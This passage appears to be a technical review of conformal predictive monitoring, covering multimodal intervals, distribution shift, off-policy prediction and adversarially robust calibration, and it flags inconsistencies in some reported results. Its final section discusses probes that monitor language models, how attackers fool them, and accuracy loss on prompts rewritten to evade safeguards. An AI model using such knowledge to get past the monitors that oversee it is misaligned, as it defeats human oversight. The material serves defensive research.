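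Other results for the eight-room building are hard to reconcile with the theory. Ordinary QPM covered 99.42% of futures in room 2, 98.47% in room 3 and 95.45% in room 6, against a target of 90%. Chance is not a plausible explanation with 4,000 calibration states and 800 test states, even if all the futures from one state behave alike. Either the calibration and test data differed or the reported figures contain an error. Some of the building's rows for combined requirements also repeat the four-room figures exactly, which suggests copying mistakes. The results for this building are therefore weak evidence about any of the methods.

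### Separate intervals for different behaviours

A single interval can also be uninformative because the system has several distinct kinds of future, or modes. A car at a junction may turn left, go straight on or turn right into a one-way street, which is forbidden. An interval that covers all three runs from a clear violation to a comfortable margin. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* introduces GenQPM, which returns a separate interval for each mode:

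1. Train a generative model on observed trajectories, so that it can produce many possible futures from a given state. The group uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps.
2. Sort the generated futures with a mode predictor, either a known rule or a trained classifier.
3. For each mode, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of robustness among its generated futures.
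4. Correct each mode's range with a conformal threshold computed from real trajectories in that mode.

Each mode's interval is guaranteed to cover at least 90% of the real trajectories in that mode, on average over states. This holds even if the generative model is inaccurate, because the thresholds come from real trajectories. For a new requirement, the method needs a new calibration but no retraining, whereas ordinary QPM needs a new network.

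Cairoli and colleagues compared GenQPM with a version that ignores modes. For GenQPM, the width is the total length covered by a state's intervals, counting overlaps once.

| Test case | Width ignoring modes | Width with modes | Coverage in each mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
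| Junction, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Junction with car and pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Navigation among obstacles | 1.09 | Infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

GenQPM roughly halved the interval width where the modes led to clearly different robustness values. It also identified the right turn as the unsafe choice at the junction. When the requirement was to keep a distance from the other car, every test trajectory was safe, and separating the modes made the intervals 18% wider. In the navigation task, two of the four modes were rare, and the generative model produced too few examples of them. As a result, some states had infinite intervals, which made the average width infinite.

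The paper concludes that every mode reached its target, but three results in its table (86.2%, 86.6% and 88.0%) are below target. These shortfalls could be due to chance, since the test sets had only 200 starting states, each with 300 trajectories.

The results above use a known rule to identify the modes. With a trained classifier, the interval widths were almost the same, but the guarantee then applies to the modes the classifier assigns. If the classifier often mistakes right turns for straight driving, the interval for "right turn" may cover fewer than 90% of actual right turns.

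## When calibration data and test cases are not exchangeable

The coverage proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples. In his Oxford talk, Paoletti described distribution shifts, which violate this assumption, as "more frequent than not". The assumption also fails when a monitor checks successive states of one run, an agent changes its behaviour, an attacker alters the input, or an optimisation algorithm chooses the input. Paoletti's group has not restored the guarantee for successive states. Its methods for the other cases replace exchangeability with different assumptions.

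### Successive states of one run

The group measured QPM's coverage on independently drawn states, but a monitor in use receives states one after another. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge in the original QPM paper that this breaks exchangeability. They simulated a trajectory of 20 states, ran the monitor on each one and plotted the intervals against simulated futures. The intervals followed the changes in robustness but tended to be slightly too narrow or too wide. They report no coverage figure for this test, and 20 dependent states would be too few to estimate one. They leave the theory for sequential data to future work.

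Exchangeability can fail because of how the calibration states are chosen. In the tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues define a monitor's error relative to a chosen distribution of states, which can be uniform over a bounded region or reflect how often the system visits each state. A monitor calibrated on uniformly drawn states may cover 90% of cases across the region but far fewer along the paths the system usually takes. Drawing calibration states from simulated runs avoids this if real runs resemble the simulated ones.

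Dependence between states causes a separate problem. If the calibration states match those met in use, the coverage proof applies to a state picked at random from a new run, so at α = 0.1 a run of 20 steps contains at most two misses (incorrect intervals) on average. But neighbouring states tend to have similar prediction errors, so the misses may cluster. With an average of two misses per run, about 88% of runs would contain at least one if misses were independent. If misses always occurred together, 10% of runs would miss at all 20 steps, leaving the controller with no correct interval, and the other runs would have no misses.

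In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) treat a whole trajectory as one example and calibrate on independent runs. At a chosen time, a network predicts the rest of the run from the states so far. One of their two algorithms computes the robustness of the predicted trajectory and bases the conformal correction on the error in that value. The other puts conformal regions around the predicted states and derives a lower bound on robustness from them.

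A new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs even if the states within it depend strongly on one another. The approach also avoids QPM's assumption that the future depends only on the current state. The network doesn't have to be retrained for a new requirement because it predicts trajectories instead of robustness.

This restores the guarantee for a check at one time chosen in advance, but does not automatically cover repeated checks during the run. A designer who wants a 90% chance that all 20 intervals are correct can set α = 0.005 for each, since the 20 error probabilities then add to at most 0.1. Finite intervals at that level require at least 199 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues also note that their probabilities are unconditional, so they average over runs and do not apply to the particular history the monitor has observed.

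The new run must still come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to systems that behave differently in the real world than in a simulator. Its guarantee requires a known upper bound on the distance between the simulated and real-world distributions.

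### Reweighting the calibration data

If the designer knows how the distribution has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. In his talk, Paoletti presented a method that Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced in 2019. It weights each calibration example by its probability density in deployment divided by its density in the calibration data. Examples more common in deployment than in calibration therefore count for more.

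Suppose a designer calibrates the obstacle-avoidance monitor on 80 dry runs and 20 wet ones, but half of the runs in deployment are wet. Each dry run gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wet run a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Suppose also that the network's errors are always larger on wet runs.

At α = 0.1, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest of the 100 scores as its threshold, which is the 11th smallest wet score. A new dry run always scores below this threshold, but a new wet run does so with probability 11/21, so coverage in use is about 76%.

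The weighted method sets the threshold at the smallest score where the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new case's weight, which the method assigns to a score of infinity. The dry scores contribute 50 in total and each wet score contributes 2.5, so the threshold rises to the 17th smallest wet score and coverage rises to about 90%.

The example is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Weighting corrects for this only if the density ratio is correct and the calibration data include every kind of case that can occur in use. Weighting could not have helped if all 100 calibration runs had been dry.

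If the brakes wear out, the same state leads to different futures than before. This is called concept drift, and it makes the density ratio depend on the outcome as well as the input. Since the new case's outcome is unknown, the method has to compute a separate threshold for every candidate outcome. That is feasible when the outcome is a single number but not when it is a long trajectory.

### Predicting the effects of a new policy

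Changing an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, causes this kind of drift. Off-policy prediction uses data collected under an old policy to forecast what will happen under a new one, which is useful when trying out the new policy would be dangerous. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) covers systems of interacting agents in which one or more switch to a new policy. The other agents keep their policies but respond to the changed behaviour, so every agent's trajectory can shift.

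They predict a region that should contain the future trajectories of all agents together. To obtain the density ratio exactly, they count the switching agents' actions as part of the outcome. The physics and the other agents' policies are the same before and after the switch, so they cancel. For one switching agent this leaves

w = the product, over all future steps, of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state),

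and the designer knows both policies. The old policy must give a non-zero probability to every action the new one might take. The ratio can also grow very quickly. If the new policy is twice as likely to brake as the old one, a future with braking at every step has a ratio of 16 after four steps and 4,096 after twelve.

The remaining difficulty is the number of candidate outcomes. Three agents moving in a plane for 12 steps produce 72 coordinates, and trying just ten values for each would mean 10⁷² candidates. Kuipers and colleagues search for a single number instead. A larger density ratio puts more weight on the infinite score and so raises the threshold. The largest ratio of any trajectory in the exact region therefore gives a threshold high enough for all of them:

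1. Train a network to predict trajectories, and score each calibration trajectory by its largest deviation from the prediction, with later steps counting less.
2. Weight the calibration scores by their density ratios.
3. For a new case, sample many futures under the new policy, using a model of the system learned from the old data. Keep each future whose score is below the threshold for its own ratio.
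4. Use the largest ratio among these futures to set one threshold for the whole region.

The search may not find the true maximum, and the designer cannot fully check whether it has. If it falls short, the region still contains every trajectory of the exact region whose ratio is no larger than the largest one found, but it may omit others, so coverage can fall below the target.

The group tested the method in a simulated race between three cars. One car took a random action with probability 0.2 under the old policy and between 0.3 and 0.7 under the new policies. The target coverage was 95%.

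| Probability of a random action | Ordinary method, old data (%) | Kuipers and colleagues, old data (%) | Ordinary method, new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.26 | 95.02 | 94.22 |
| 0.4 | 94.32 | 94.94 | 94.45 |
| 0.5 | 93.92 | 94.78 | 94.24 |
| 0.6 | 93.79 | 95.23 | 94.39 |
| 0.7 | 92.99 | 95.51 | 94.16 |

The "new data" column is a benchmark that calibrates on data from the new policy, which would not be available in practice. At the largest shift, ordinary conformal prediction on old data fell two points short of the target. The benchmark also fell short, by 0.84 points, so only about 1.2 points of the shortfall appear to come from the shift. The new method reached the target with an average threshold only about 6% higher than the benchmark's.

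This was a favourable test, because the search sampled futures from the same simulator that generated the data. In a second environment, with three agents moving among landmarks, the search used a learned model and the policy shifts had a larger effect. The ordinary method lost up to 20 percentage points of coverage. The new method kept 95% coverage for small and moderate shifts but fell below it for the largest, though by much less than the ordinary method. Up to 6.6% of its prediction regions were unbounded, so they contained the outcome automatically. Kuipers and colleagues note that very large shifts in the racing task also lead to trivial regions, but they omit those results.

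Density ratios cannot be used when the shift is unknown. In that case, Kuipers and colleagues point to adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the coverage level during operation in response to the misses observed so far. For a predictive monitor, this feedback comes late because the true robustness is known only once the time horizon has passed.

### Inputs altered by an attacker

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) construct regions that contain the true output with probability at least 1−α even if an attacker changes the input by up to a size ε. The designer chooses ε and how to measure size, for example as the largest change to any one coordinate or as the Euclidean length of the whole change.

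The method uses neural network verification tools to bound a network's outputs over all inputs within ε of a given one. These bounds give a lower and an upper bound on each class's nonconformity score. The first variant runs verification at inference and keeps in the prediction region every class whose lower bound does not exceed the ordinary threshold.

| Class | Score of the observed input | Bounds on the score within ε | In the ordinary region? | In the robust region? |
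|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 to 0.94 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.99 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.79 | Yes | Yes |

The method keeps class 1 in the prediction set because some input within ε would give it a score as low as 0.23, and that input could be the original. No input within ε would give class 2 a score below 0.79, so the method can safely exclude it.

The guarantee holds because the original input lies within ε of the altered one, so the lower bound on the true class's score is no higher than its score on the original input. The robust region for the altered input therefore contains the true class whenever the ordinary region for the original input would have. The original inputs must still be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and the attacker must stay within ε.

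The second variant runs verification during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with its upper bound within ε, which raises the threshold, and then uses ordinary scores at runtime. This suits a monitor better because verification can be slow. It took about 0.5 seconds per image for one test network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one. However, changing ε requires a new calibration.

Both variants also work for numerical outputs. With quantile predictions like QPM's, verification at inference sets the ends of the interval to the lowest possible lower quantile and the highest possible upper quantile, then applies the usual conformal correction. Jeary and colleagues tested this on simulated agents, predicting their total reward over five steps rather than the robustness of an STL requirement.

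The table gives coverage under attack as a percentage, followed by the average number of classes in the region or, for the reward, the average interval length. The target coverage was 90%.

| Task | ε | Ordinary | Verified at inference | Verified at calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 classes | 0.03 | 87.8 / 1.72 | 98.6 / 4.45 | 99.5 / 5.02 |
| Images, 100 classes | 0.02 | 89.0 / 6.70 | 97.1 / 22.53 | 98.3 / 23.68 |
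| Images, 200 classes | 0.02 | 88.6 / 38.20 | 95.8 / 72.49 | 96.5 / 77.76 |
| Reward, agents and an adversary | 0.01 | 87.1 / 0.480 | 92.8 / 0.605 | 91.0 / 0.534 |
| Reward, agents and an adversary | 0.04 | 74.5 / 0.490 | 98.5 / 0.855 | 96.6 / 0.806 |

The robust regions always reached the target coverage, but on images they were roughly two or three times the size of the ordinary regions, even though the attacks lowered ordinary coverage by only one or two points. They are this large because they allow for the worst possible change within ε, which may be more harmful than the attacks tested, and because the verification tools give only approximate bounds. The case for the robust method is much stronger on the reward task with ε = 0.04, where ordinary coverage fell to 74.5%.

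A larger ε protects against stronger attacks but makes the regions larger, and the theorem does not cover attacks that exceed ε. The method also gives the designer no way to determine which ε is realistic. For large networks, exact verification takes too long and approximate bounds become too loose to be useful.

Earlier robust methods used randomised smoothing, which averages scores over many noisy copies of an input. In the comparison by Jeary and colleagues, one such method returned every class for every image. On the datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes, an improved version returned an average of 8.36, 26.38 and 90.64 classes respectively. Verification gave smaller regions on all three datasets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) later reduced the number of noisy copies smoothing needs from around 10,000 per input to as few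 as 150, and also produced smaller regions.

Paoletti's talk lists a journal version of the group's method in the 2026 volume of *Pattern Recognition*. He added that verification at calibration also protects against poisoning, in which an attacker alters the calibration data. If the attacker changes only the inputs, by at most ε, each upper bound is at least as high as the score of the original input, so the threshold is high enough for unaltered test cases. This argument does not cover an attacker who also changes the test input by up to ε.

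### Inputs chosen by an optimiser

A counterfactual explanation is the closest input to a given one for which a model gives the desired outcome. For a refused loan application, it would show the smallest change to the applicant's finances that would lead to approval. The model may be unreliable at that input, so CONFEX, which Bilkhoo, Kazemi, Paoletti and Hosseini introduced in 2025, considers only inputs whose conformal region contains a single class.

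The search breaks exchangeability because an optimiser selects the input and may pick one unlike any in the calibration data. As Paoletti explained, CONFEX addresses this with a form of localized conformal prediction. It uses a tree to divide the input space into boxes and stores a separate threshold for each box. These thresholds are much easier to include in the optimisation problem than a new set of weights for every candidate input.

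The thresholds give average coverage for cases that arise naturally within each box. An optimiser searches for its input instead of drawing one of these cases at random, so it could choose an input from the part of a box where the model is wrong. Applying the guarantee to the chosen input therefore means assuming that this input behaves like the other cases in its box.

### Probes that monitor language models

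The group also plans to apply its robust method to probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept, such as harmful content, from a language model's internal activations. Probes make errors, and an attacker can fool them. The project, *Verifiably Robust Conformal Probes for LLMs*, aims to bound the error with conformal prediction and to keep the bound valid when an attack shifts the activations by a limited amount. In November 2025, Paoletti presented no results from the project, but said that it was at an early stage and that Open Philanthropy had recently funded it.

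Probes avoid the main limitation of verification, because the tool has to analyse only the small classifier, not the language model. A linear probe, which computes w·h + b from the activations h, can be verified without special software, because changing h by a Euclidean distance of at most ε changes the result by at most ε times the length of w.

Choosing ε is harder because attackers usually change the prompt, not the activations directly. Paoletti argued that defences applied to activations carry over to several kinds of input attack. The shift can be large. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reports that a classifier sorting prompts into one safe class and 13 risk classes was 78.54% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59.14% accurate on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. Such rewrites can change the wording freely, so a designer would have to measure how far they move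 the activations before choosing ε.
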